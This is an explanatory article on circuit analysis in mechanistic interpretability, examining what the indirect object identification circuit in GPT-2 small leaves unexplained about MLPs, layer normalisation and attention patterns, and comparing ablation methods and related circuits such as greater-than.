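# What circuit analysis leaves out when MLPs, layer normalisation and attention patterns are unexplained

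## The parts of a transformer and what a circuit claims to explain

Circuit analysis is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A researcher picks one narrow behaviour of a language model, looks for the components that produce it, and describes what each contributes. The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It describes 26 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explain what the model's MLP layers do, what effect layer normalisation has, or why one group of heads attends to the word it does. How much these gaps matter depends on what researchers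 mean by a circuit and how they test one.

### One token through one block

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for what comes next. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, computes these scores by keeping one vector per position and adding to it repeatedly. In GPT-2 small the vector has 768 entries. It starts as a learned vector for the token plus another for its position, and then passes through twelve blocks, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP. This running vector is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write one block's update as

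r_new = r_old + a + m

where a is the combined output of the attention heads and m is the output of the MLP. After the last block, one more matrix turns the vector into logits. The stream does no processing of its own, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress. Its final value is just the starting vector plus everything that the components have added, so a researcher can ask how much each term in the sum contributed.

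Take the last token of the example, "to". Before any component reads the stream, the model normalises it:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β, with σ = √(mean of (x − μ)² + ε)

Here μ is the mean of the entries of x, σ is their standard deviation, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Many newer models use RMSNorm, the same formula without the subtraction of μ. Most of the formula does not complicate analysis. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that γ, β and the subtraction of μ can be folded into the weights of neighbouring layers. The division by σ cannot, because σ depends on x. If x doubles, σ doubles too and the output stays practically the same, whereas a linear function would double its output.

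Next come the heads. Each has four weight matrices. From the normalised vector x_i at the current position a head computes a query, q_i = W_Q x_i, and from the vector at every position j up to and including the current one it computes a key, k_j = W_K x_j. The attention score is their product:

s(i, j) = q_i · k_j = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

(Implementations also divide the score by a constant.) A softmax then turns the scores into the attention pattern, a set of positive weights that sum to one:

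A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ_n exp(s(i, n))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the last score rises from 0 to 2, the first weight falls to 0.42, although nothing at the first position has changed. The head's output is the pattern times what the two remaining matrices extract from each position:

h(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) W_O W_V x_j

In Elhage and colleagues' terms, the QK circuit sets a head's attention pattern and the OV circuit sets what the head writes. "Circuit" here means only a product of matrices. Once the pattern is fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors x_j, so the head's own nonlinearity lies entirely in how it computes the pattern.

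Last comes the MLP, which works on one position at a time:

m(x) = W_out g(W_in x)

Ignoring constant terms, an MLP layer computes W_out g(W_in x), where x is the layer's input vector. W_in expands x to four times its width, which gives 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 small. Then g acts on each neuron separately, and W_out projects the result back to the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2, g is GeLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero.

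A block is nonlinear in three places: the division inside normalisation, the computation of the attention pattern, and the activation function of the MLP. Everything else is matrix multiplication and addition, which a researcher can split into separate contributions. The three gaps in the indirect object account are in these same three places.

### The attention-only starting point

Elhage and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty in 2021 by studying toy transformers that had at most two layers, with attention heads but no MLPs, and by leaving layer normalisation out of their equations. They omitted MLPs because they had made little headway with them, and they called this omission "a major weakness of our work". They considered layer normalisation a more superficial matter, because all of it except a variable scaling can be merged into adjacent weights.

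The main way to analyse the simplified model is to run it twice, recording every attention pattern on the first run and using those patterns on the second instead of computing new ones. With the patterns fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so multiplying out the matrices shows how much each source token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token.

They also explained some of the patterns themselves. In their two-layer model they found induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. After "Mrs Brown … Mrs", such a head attends to "Brown" because a head in the first layer has already copied information about "Mrs" into the residual stream at that position. The induction head's key at "Brown" contains this information and matches the query from the second "Mrs", so the score is high. In an explained attention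 pattern like this one, the score is traced back to particular contents of the stream and to the component that put them there.

Elhage and colleagues did not expect the approach to cover full-size models. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many heads interact with them, so one can understand less than the remaining third without explaining the MLPs. The framework's vocabulary has lasted nonetheless. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, restated the framework in terms of features, meaning properties of the text that the model represents internally. He kept the distinction between what a head reads and writes and where it attends.

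### Circuits, knockouts and faithfulness

Circuit analysis treats a model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the flows of information between them. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. Researchers choose the nodes before they search for the circuit, and if they leave out MLPs, the search cannot show that MLPs belong to it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tabulates seven earlier studies, of which three used attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and two, including the indirect object study, used heads alone. Arora and colleagues use individual MLP neurons.

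Researchers also have to measure the behaviour, usually by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. In the example, this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts of this type. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

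To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the logit difference remains. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the component's usual average. Mean ablation substitutes the average output over a set of comparison prompts, and resample ablation substitutes the output from one other prompt. Miller and colleagues point out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the comparison prompts, so anything constant across them, such as general grammar, remains. Wang and colleagues made their comparison prompts by filling the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, because an average over the original prompts would have preserved the fact that a name occurs twice.

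Faithfulness is the degree to which the circuit, tested this way, matches the whole model. The simplest measure divides the circuit's logit difference by the whole model's. For the indirect object circuit, this is 3.10 divided by 3.56, or 87 per cent. Arora and colleagues first subtract from both figures the score that remains when every node is ablated, so that the measure excludes what the model would score without the circuit.

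A toy model shows how these definitions behave. It has three components. A and B each output 1 if a name in the prompt repeats and 0 if none does. C outputs a number between 0 and 2 that has nothing to do with repetition and averages 1. The logit difference is

3 × max(A, B) + C

On a prompt with a repeated name, where C outputs 1, the whole model scores 4. If a researcher proposes that the circuit is A alone and ablates B and C, the result depends on the ablation method. Zero ablation leaves a score of 3, or 75 per cent of the whole model's score. Mean ablation over prompts without repeated names sets B to 0 and C to 1, which leaves 4, or 100 per cent. Resample ablation from a prompt where B output 0 and C output 2 leaves 5, or 125 per cent.

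The scores of real circuits also depend on the ablation method. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report baseline-subtracted scores for the indirect object circuit of 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resample ablation.

The grade of 100 per cent also doesn't show that B does the same job as A, and that removing A from the whole model therefore changes nothing. Wang and colleagues use a similar case, two identical circuits joined by an OR, to argue for a further test called completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when researchers remove the same components from both. Completeness would reveal B but not the max operation. Every score depended on the max operation, which ran in every experiment, but no proposed circuit includes it because it was never a candidate.

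### Four ways to leave a part unexplained

The max operation is a part that *runs as normal*, meaning that it computes its output with its original weights from whatever input it receives, altered or not. Wang and colleagues treated MLPs and layer normalisation this way in the experiments behind their circuit. To match them, Zhang and colleagues also intervened only on attention heads in their 2026 case study of the same task. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) instead tests a circuit of MLP neurons for arithmetic while all attention heads, and all MLP neurons before layer 16, run unmodified. In each case the unmodified parts help to produce the circuit's score. A high score therefore supports the claim that the listed components are enough when the rest of the model is running, which is much weaker than the claim that they are enough on their own.

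Other studies *freeze* a part, which means they record its value on the prompt under study and hold it there. If something upstream changes, an MLP that runs as normal responds to the change, but a frozen attention pattern does not. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze attention patterns and the denominators of normalisation to draw attribution graphs, which show how the active features on a single prompt influence each other and the output. They acknowledge that their graphs trace the information that flows between positions, "but not why the model moved that information". Freezing normalisation can also cause large errors. Baroni and colleagues found that treating its scale as constant misestimates the direct effects of heads in GPT-2 small by about half their size.

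Freezing can also apply to parts of the MLP. The Llama 3 models use the SiLU activation function, which multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. Arora and colleagues rank neurons by importance while holding this factor, the attention pattern and the RMSNorm denominator at their recorded values. They then test the chosen neurons in the original model, with nothing frozen. This limits the harm from freezing, because a bad ranking would show up as a poor score.

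Freezing the whole output of an MLP is less attractive, since it would cut off every influence that passes through the layer. Ameisen and colleagues have the part *replaced by an approximation* instead. They train a transcoder, a substitute for the MLP built from many features of which few are active at once, and record what it gets wrong:

MLP output = transcoder output + error

Adding the error back makes the replacement's output match the MLP's exactly on the prompt under study. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is no evidence that anyone has understood the layer. In the attribution graph, the error appears as a node that influences other nodes but has no inputs of its own, so any path traced back to it ends there. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, reviewing the method with researchers from several other organisations, report that in many cases such nodes are too prevalent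 for them to trace the important circuits. An advantage of this approach over letting an MLP run as normal is that it shows how much is left unexplained.

Finally, researchers may have *observed but not derived* what a part does. Wang and colleagues report that four heads, which they named S-Inhibition heads, attend from the last token to the second mention of the repeated name with an average weight of 0.51. This measurement is sound, and it is enough to start investigating what the heads copy from that position. A derivation would start from the QK circuit and show which contents of the residual stream at the two positions combine to give a high score, as Elhage and colleagues did for induction heads. Without a derivation, there is little basis for predicting where the heads will attend in a sentence with a different structure. When Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which both names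 occur twice, the same heads also attended to the second mention of the other name, which their account had not covered.

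## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small and what its authors left unexplained

Researchers still use the task, the circuit and the search method that Wang and colleagues published in 2022. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, call indirect object identification the most widely used task for finding circuits. Wang and colleagues explained some links in the circuit much better than others, and they acknowledged most of the poorly explained ones.

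### The task and the proposed algorithm

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary is the indirect object, or recipient, and John is the subject. Wang and colleagues label four positions. IO is "Mary", S1 and S2 are the first and second "John", and END is the final "to", where the model predicts the next token. They built their prompts from 15 templates, with names from a list of 100 and places and objects from a list of 20 words. Either name can come first. Every name, place and object is a single token, so positions match across prompts from the same template.

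On these prompts, GPT-2 small gives the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3 per cent of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. Its average probability for the indirect object is only 49 per cent, because other tokens could also follow "to". The logit difference compares only the two names, so the circuit accounts for how the model ranks them but not for why it predicts a name.

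A simple algorithm is enough to make the choice:

1. Identify all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that their circuit implements this algorithm. They sort the circuit's heads into seven classes. They number each head by layer and then by position within the layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

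| Class | Heads | Job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and also signal the position of the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
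| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying if the Name Movers are knocked out |

These add up to 26 heads, as in the preprint's abstract. Wang and colleagues count 28 in the conference abstract, also in seven classes. At the positions where they matter, the 26 heads make up 1.1 per cent of the model's pairs of head and token position.

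The Negative Name Movers reduce the model's confidence in the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model avoid the high training loss that comes from confident mistakes.

### Path patching, step by step

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the logits. At each stage, they used path patching, a technique they introduced, to find which earlier heads directly influenced the part they had just identified.

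The method needs a sender, which is a head, and a receiver, which is the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream. It also needs two prompts, the original and a comparison prompt. Suppose the sender is the S-Inhibition head 7.3 and the receiver is the query of the Name Mover 9.9. The procedure is then as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the output of every head.
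2. Run the original prompt again. Give head 7.3 its output from the comparison prompt, and freeze every other head at its original output. Let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute from the altered residual stream. Record the query that 9.9 would now form.
3. Run the original prompt once more with nothing changed except that 9.9 receives this recorded query. Let everything after it respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

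If the logit difference drops, head 7.3 normally helps the model produce the right answer by affecting head 9.9's query. Wang and colleagues average each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Freezing the heads in step 2 blocks indirect routes through other heads, such as the one from 7.3 through 8.6 to 9.9, but not routes through MLPs. MLP layers 7 and 8 lie between 7.3 and 9.9, so the altered information can reach 9.9 in four ways: directly along the residual stream, through MLP 7, through MLP 8, or through both in turn. Path patching gives one number for all four combined. With n MLP layers in between, there are 2ⁿ routes. Eight MLP layers lie between the Duplicate Token head 0.1 and the value input of the S-Inhibition head 8.10, so what the paper counts as a direct effect combines 256 routes.

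Wang and colleagues state that their direct paths include those through MLPs. They concentrated on heads because only heads move information between positions, which the task requires. This choice is sound for finding out which positions exchange information, but less helpful for finding out what a head writes. If patching head 0.1 disturbs head 8.10, the experiment can't show whether 0.1 wrote the position of the first "John" itself or something cruder that an MLP turned into a usable signal.

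Recomputing layer normalisation also mixes effects, because a change in one head's output can change the size of the residual stream and so rescale everything else the receiver reads from it.

Later researchers kept these conventions. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) patches only the paths between attention heads and lets the MLPs recompute, citing the original study. *APP* (2025) automates the search but still leaves MLPs out of the candidates. It scores every earlier head by its influence on a receiver, keeps the heads that pass two thresholds, and uses them as the receivers in the next round. More distant heads have to meet a stricter standard.

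### Three random names

The comparison prompt determines what path patching can detect. Wang and colleagues use the same three-name prompts as in their knockouts. For the example sentence, one might be "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". This prompt removes the identities of Mary and John and the repetition of a name, but keeps the grammar, the positions of the names and the expectation that somebody will receive a drink.

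To knock out a head, "Interpretability in the Wild" replaces its output with an average taken separately for each template, because a position that holds a name in one template may hold a verb in another. An earlier version of the experiments averaged over the original two-name prompts, and knocking out the heads that detect duplicates then had little effect.

The three-name prompts fixed this problem, but they also limit what the analysis can find. A head that recognised "gave a drink to" as calling for a recipient would not show up, because its output would be the same on both kinds of prompt. This suits a study of how the model chooses between two names, but it leaves the 26 heads as an incomplete list of what helps GPT-2 small complete the sentence.

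### From the answer back to the repeated name

When Wang and colleagues patched the paths from each head to the logits, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raised the logit difference, and 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it. The three heads that raised it had an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. The higher their attention weight on a name, the more strongly they wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

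The Name Movers also passed a test based on their weights. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix as though the head attended only there, and converted the result into logits. For all three Name Movers, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. This is good evidence that these heads copy names in general. The test still involves an MLP, because the researchers took the residual stream after the first MLP layer rather than using the name's bare embedding.

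Wang and colleagues next looked for what makes the Name Movers attend to "Mary". They set aside the heads' values, which the copying test had covered, and the keys, because they argued that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information about the task. That left the queries, which are strongly influenced by four heads they named the S-Inhibition heads. When they patched the paths from all four at once, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

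To find out what these heads pass on, they replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. They could keep the position of the first "John" while making the repeated name a random one, or keep the name and swap the positions of "Mary" and the first "John". The logit difference started at 3.55. It fell to 2.45 with a random name and to −0.99 with the positions swapped. With both the name and the position reversed it reached −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The whole pattern fits a simple sum:

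logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the name is correct, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is reversed. The formula's mean error is 7 per cent of the original logit difference.

Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name. This finding is more specific than the three-step algorithm and somewhat at odds with its wording. The model mostly steers the Name Movers away from a position where a name appeared, rather than removing "John" from a list of names.

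The S-Inhibition heads do not attend to that place, so they must get the information from elsewhere. Path patching into their values led to two Duplicate Token heads and two Induction heads, all active at the second "John". Altering the position information in these four heads' outputs lowered the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as altering it in the S-Inhibition heads' outputs. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. The Induction heads depend on heads 2.2 and 4.11, which mark "went" as the token after "John".

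As a check outside the task, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after it. They call the other heads in these two classes, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, "fuzzy" because their attention is weak or spread over several tokens.

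Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads unexpectedly when they knocked out all three Name Movers to check for missed copies. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads made up for the loss. Head 10.7, normally a Negative Name Mover, began to help. The researchers counted as backups the eight heads with the largest effects outside the other classes, using a 2 per cent cut-off that they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like Name Movers under normal conditions. The researchers suggest that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, the random disabling of parts of a network during training, but they did not test this.

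### What the 87 per cent measures

Wang and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness at 87 per cent after knocking out every head outside the circuit, as well as the circuit's own heads at positions where their account gives them no role.

The test is less strict than the circuit diagram implies. As Miller and colleagues point out, the circuit is defined by particular connections between heads, but the test removes whole heads. Each remaining head can therefore influence any later remaining head, even if the circuit includes no connection between them. The 87 per cent is a score for the 26 heads and some undescribed connections between them, together with the MLPs and normalisation steps, which run as normal.

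The figure also doesn't justify the choice of these 26 heads. Wang and colleagues tested a reduced circuit without the Negative and Backup Name Movers and the three fuzzy heads, which leaves 13. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, closer than the full circuit's. The argument for the larger circuit depends on how the two circuits respond to further knockouts, but even the larger one failed the hardest of these tests.

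The score is also an average over prompts that the model almost always gets right. Zhang and colleagues looked separately at the prompts on which GPT-2 small gives the wrong name the higher probability. Under mean ablation, the circuit's choice matched the model's on 99.5 per cent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong. The circuit therefore gives the right answer on most of the prompts where the model fails, which makes it a poor guide to when the model will fail, even though it is a fair account of how the model usually succeeds.

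### The gaps the authors named

Wang and colleagues left the embedding matrices, MLPs and layer normalisation unchanged in all their main experiments. They knew that the MLPs were important, because the model could no longer do the task when a preliminary experiment knocked out all but the first, but they left a closer study to future work. They acknowledge in a footnote that their measure of how strongly a head writes towards a name is not properly scaled, because it skips the final normalisation. They tried approximations that included it, but these were complicated and gave similar plots.

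Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John", where the information about the repetition is. They found no head with a significant direct effect on the queries at the final "to". The three-name prompts may partly explain this, because a query that depends on grammar would be much the same in both kinds of sentence.

Elsewhere in the paper, they list checks they omitted for lack of time. For the Duplicate Token heads, they would have liked to examine the QK matrix, to see whether it gives a high score when two tokens are the same, and the OV matrix, to see whether it copies information about position. Their test on random tokens showed where these heads attend, which is evidence about what the QK matrix does but not about what the OV matrix does. For the Induction heads, they omitted the weight analysis that Elhage and colleagues had done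 on toy models in 2021.

This omission matters because the induction heads have an unusual role here. In the 2021 account, an induction head that attends to "went" makes "went" more likely as the next token. In the indirect object circuit, its output has to indicate to later heads where the first "John" was. Wang and colleagues say they did not investigate how it does so and have no complete answer, but they expect the signal to encode the distance between the two mentions of the name. In support, they report that lengthening the beginning of the sentence, which moves both mentions but keeps the distance between them the same, left the logit difference at 3.57.

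Weights and interventions both support the last link in the circuit, where the Name Movers copy "Mary". The gaps are concentrated in the middle. Some heads there produce a signal whose form is unknown, and other heads pick it up by attending to the right token, though why they attend to that token is also unknown. Up to eight MLP layers may transform the signal along the way. Interventions show convincingly that the information passes through these heads, but the mechanism is mostly unexplained.

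Wang and colleagues also caution against generalising to other models. GPT-2 small is much smaller than the leading models were even in 2022. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found a small set of heads that directly affect the logits, but not all of these heads attended to the two names.

### How the circuit is summarised

Wang and colleagues mostly claim no more than this evidence supports. They call their work an "attempt" at reverse-engineering, say that the circuit completes "the bulk" of the task, and mention in the abstract that gaps remain. Their strongest claim is that they "isolated, understood and validated a set of attention heads", but their own list of limitations shows that "understood" is too strong for the S-Inhibition heads.

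Later summaries tend to omit that the finding applies only to attention heads. Chen and colleagues write that the 2022 study found a sparse subnetwork that contributes to the task, while the remaining components "can be largely ablated with minimal effect". This is true of the remaining heads but not of the MLPs.

Chen and colleagues give a good reason to speak of "a circuit", as the original paper's title does, rather than *the* indirect object circuit. They searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections, between MLPs as well as heads, that could do the task with every other connection set to zero. They found two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. Success at the task therefore doesn't identify a single mechanism. However, choosing the right name is a weaker requirement than matching the model's logit difference, so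 neither set is necessarily a better description of the model.

The head labels are now used as a reference answer for testing AI systems. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that works out the roles of a circuit's components, and they compared its explanations with published ones. Claude Opus 4.1, the language model behind the agent, had memorised this circuit. When asked about it without any experimental results, it listed five classes of heads with their numbers and roles, nearly all correctly, though it put 1.4 and 2.2 among the Duplicate Token heads. Haklay and colleagues give the agent the list of components in advance, which for this circuit is 18 heads and no MLPs, so the test doesn't cover what the MLPs do. For the Duplicate Token and Induction heads, the agent's score depends on agreement with descriptions that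 the original researchers had not fully checked.

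## What MLPs do in circuits described through attention heads

The indirect object circuit consists of attention heads, but GPT-2 small cannot do the task without its MLPs. Wang and colleagues report the evidence in an appendix. They knocked out each of the twelve MLP layers in turn and measured the logit difference, which is 3.56 in the intact model. Knocking out the first layer, MLP 0, made the logit difference negative, meaning the model gave the repeated name a higher logit than the correct one. Knocking out any other single layer did little harm, but knocking out all eleven later layers together reduced the logit difference to −1.1, a similar effect to knocking out MLP 0 alone.

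### Why harmless knockouts can add up

The single knockouts don't show that the later MLPs are dispensable. In the earlier toy model, with a logit difference of 3 × max(A, B) + C, setting either A or B to zero changes nothing, because the other still signals the repeated name. Setting both to zero lowers the logit difference by 3. Real attention heads can behave similarly, because once a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, raising that token's score further has almost no effect.

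Redundancy is only one possible explanation for the result in GPT-2. The score fell 4.66 points, from 3.56 to −1.1. If the eleven MLP layers contributed equally and independently, removing one would lower the score by 0.42, or 12 per cent of its intact value, which might also look minor. Alternatively, removing all eleven may change the residual stream so much that the remaining heads would fail at almost any task. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to knock out MLPs in pairs and larger groups, and test the damaged model on other tasks.

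The negative score implies that the remaining components must favour the repeated name, because a model that could no longer distinguish the two names should score about zero on average. Perhaps some heads still copy names from the sentence, and "John" has an advantage because it occurs twice. The missing MLPs would then matter more for suppressing "John" than for copying names, but the experiment doesn't test this.

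### The first MLP as part of the embedding

A common view is that MLP 0 extends the embedding, turning each token's starting vector into a fuller representation for later layers to use. In an online discussion, *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, one participant said with medium confidence that MLP 0 is "basically part of the embed", but had not checked whether this held for other sizes of GPT-2.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) provides better evidence. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vectors into logits, so a token's starting vector tends to favour predicting that same token again. McDougall and colleagues tested whether later layers need this vector by subtracting it from the residual stream just after MLP 0 had added its output. Across 3,000 documents, the model's average prediction error fell very slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.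 Later layers must therefore be able to get a token's identity from what the first block has written, probably from MLP 0's output.

The same researchers also found MLP 0 at work in the indirect object task. They studied head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover, which attends more to "Mary" than to the first "John". The difference between its two attention scores is

Δs = x_ENDᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K (x_IO − x_S1)

Each x is a sum of component outputs, so Δs splits into one term for every pair of components. The largest terms combined the outputs of Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 at the final "to" with the output of MLP 0 at the names. A head in the published circuit therefore distinguishes the names largely by using an MLP's output.

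Treating MLP 0 as part of the embedding doesn't fully account for what head 10.7 reads. McDougall and colleagues took the text on which the head is most useful and kept only the part of its key input that lies along the "effective embedding", the vector that a token produces after MLP 0 when attention is switched off. The head's attention to its two most important tokens fell by a median of 0.09, a large drop given that it averaged 0.21. When all the earlier layers processed each token, but without information from its neighbours, the median drop was 0.06. Treating MLP 0 as part of the embedding also doesn't explain what the layer adds to the token's starting vector.

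MLP 0 matters in other tasks too. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found that MLP 0 and MLP 9 were both highly important when GPT-2 small continued sequences such as "1 2 3". The role of MLP 9 is easier to see. When the residual stream is converted into logits after each layer, the top-ranked token is the last number in the prompt at some point between MLP 6 and MLP 8, and the next number from MLP 9 onwards. Months show the same switch at MLP 9, while number words are less regular. A single later MLP can thus be important when the model has to produce something that is not in the prompt, whereas the indirect object task only requires it to choose between two names that are already there.

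### A circuit with MLPs inside it

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied number comparison, another task of this kind. They gave GPT-2 small the kind of sentence found in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a valid completion is a number above 32. They varied the noun, the century and the start year, and used only years that GPT-2 splits into two tokens. They measured the total probability of the valid two-digit years minus that of the invalid ones. This difference averaged 81.7 per cent over 10,000 sentences.

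For path patching, Hanna and colleagues replaced the start year's last two digits with "01". A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, which raises the probability of wrong answers. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they considered MLPs as well as heads for the circuit. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the logits. An MLP has no access to earlier positions, so they then searched for the heads that bring the start year to these MLPs. They added six, including 5.5 and 6.9, which are induction heads in the indirect object circuit.

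In this circuit, the heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs make the comparison. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after the start year, and MLP 11 favours roughly the first fifty of those years. MLP 8 works mainly through the other MLPs. Patching its direct path to the logits reduced performance by 14 per cent, while patching its paths through later MLPs reduced it by 39 per cent. For MLP 10, the drops were 56 and 16 per cent.

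To test the circuit, they ran the components outside it on the "01" sentences. The score was 72.7 per cent, which they report as 89.5 per cent of the original performance. In the reverse test, with the circuit on the "01" sentences and everything else on the normal ones, the score was −36.6 per cent. The first test is stricter than the one used for the indirect object circuit, because MLPs outside the circuit no longer receive the right information. It still leaves some MLP processing untested, because the main version of the circuit begins at the heads and whatever earlier layers do to the start year runs as normal. An appendix extends the circuit back to the input tokens.

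Hanna and colleagues also examined the 3,072 neurons of MLP 10 one by one. Patching most of them had almost no effect. Even the most important neurons cannot make the comparison alone, because neuron n changes the logits by

a_n(Y) × u_n

where Y is the start year, a_n(Y) is a single number, the neuron's activation, and u_n is a fixed list of logit changes. The activation can strengthen, weaken or reverse the pattern in u_n, but it can't move the boundary between valid and invalid years from 32 to 41. A group of neurons can. As an invented example, one neuron might favour years after 30 and be active for start years near 30, while another does the same for 60. In GPT-2, the summed output of the ten most important neurons is a rough version of greater-than, and adding more neurons makes it sharper.

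How the MLPs compute these activations is still unclear. Removing the dimensions in which their input vectors are neatly ordered by start year hardly affected performance, although this order looks like a natural basis for comparing years. Removing all linearly extractable information about the start year from the heads' output lowered the score only to 64.7 per cent. Hanna and colleagues say they have no conclusive answer, and that the MLPs could be using a memorised table of which years follow which. Researchers have worked out the MLP's computation in much more detail for modular addition in a toy model.

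The circuit still helps explain some of the model's mistakes. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 should predict a number smaller than 32, but it uses the same circuit and predicts a larger one.

Later work has included MLPs in circuits more often than it has explained them. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used both heads and MLPs as nodes when they searched for circuits in Pythia, a family of open models. But they measured only heads when they checked whether the indirect object algorithm stays the same during training. They found that Name Movers and similar heads account for more than 70 per cent of the direct effect that all heads have on the logits. This total excludes MLPs, so a large contribution from them would not lower the figure. They tracked heads because the general behaviour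 of the MLPs in tasks such as greater-than is "poorly understood".

### The same task without MLPs

The indirect object task doesn't require MLPs. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version of it. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, one of the names again, and a final marker. The model must then give the other name. A model with one layer, one head and neither MLPs nor normalisation gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. The same model with two heads was right every time.

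The first head attends to both names in the opening pair and writes roughly their sum. The second attends to the repeated name's second mention and to the name that occurs once, and writes roughly the difference between the two names. If John is the repeated name, the outputs add up to the right answer:

(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary

The division of labour is less clean than this, because the second head's output also points partly towards the sum.

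The knockouts show that GPT-2's MLPs play an essential part in the task, so an account of its heads alone is incomplete. Adhikari's model manages without MLPs, but its version of the task is much easier. It has six names and only 60 possible sequences, all of which appear in every training batch, so perfect accuracy doesn't show how well it would handle unseen inputs. The repeated name always comes at the same position, and a version without position information reached only about 70 per cent accuracy. The model also has eight tokens and eight dimensions, enough to give each token its own direction. GPT-2 has to fit many thousands of tokens into 768 dimensions, so an extended embedding has far more to do there.

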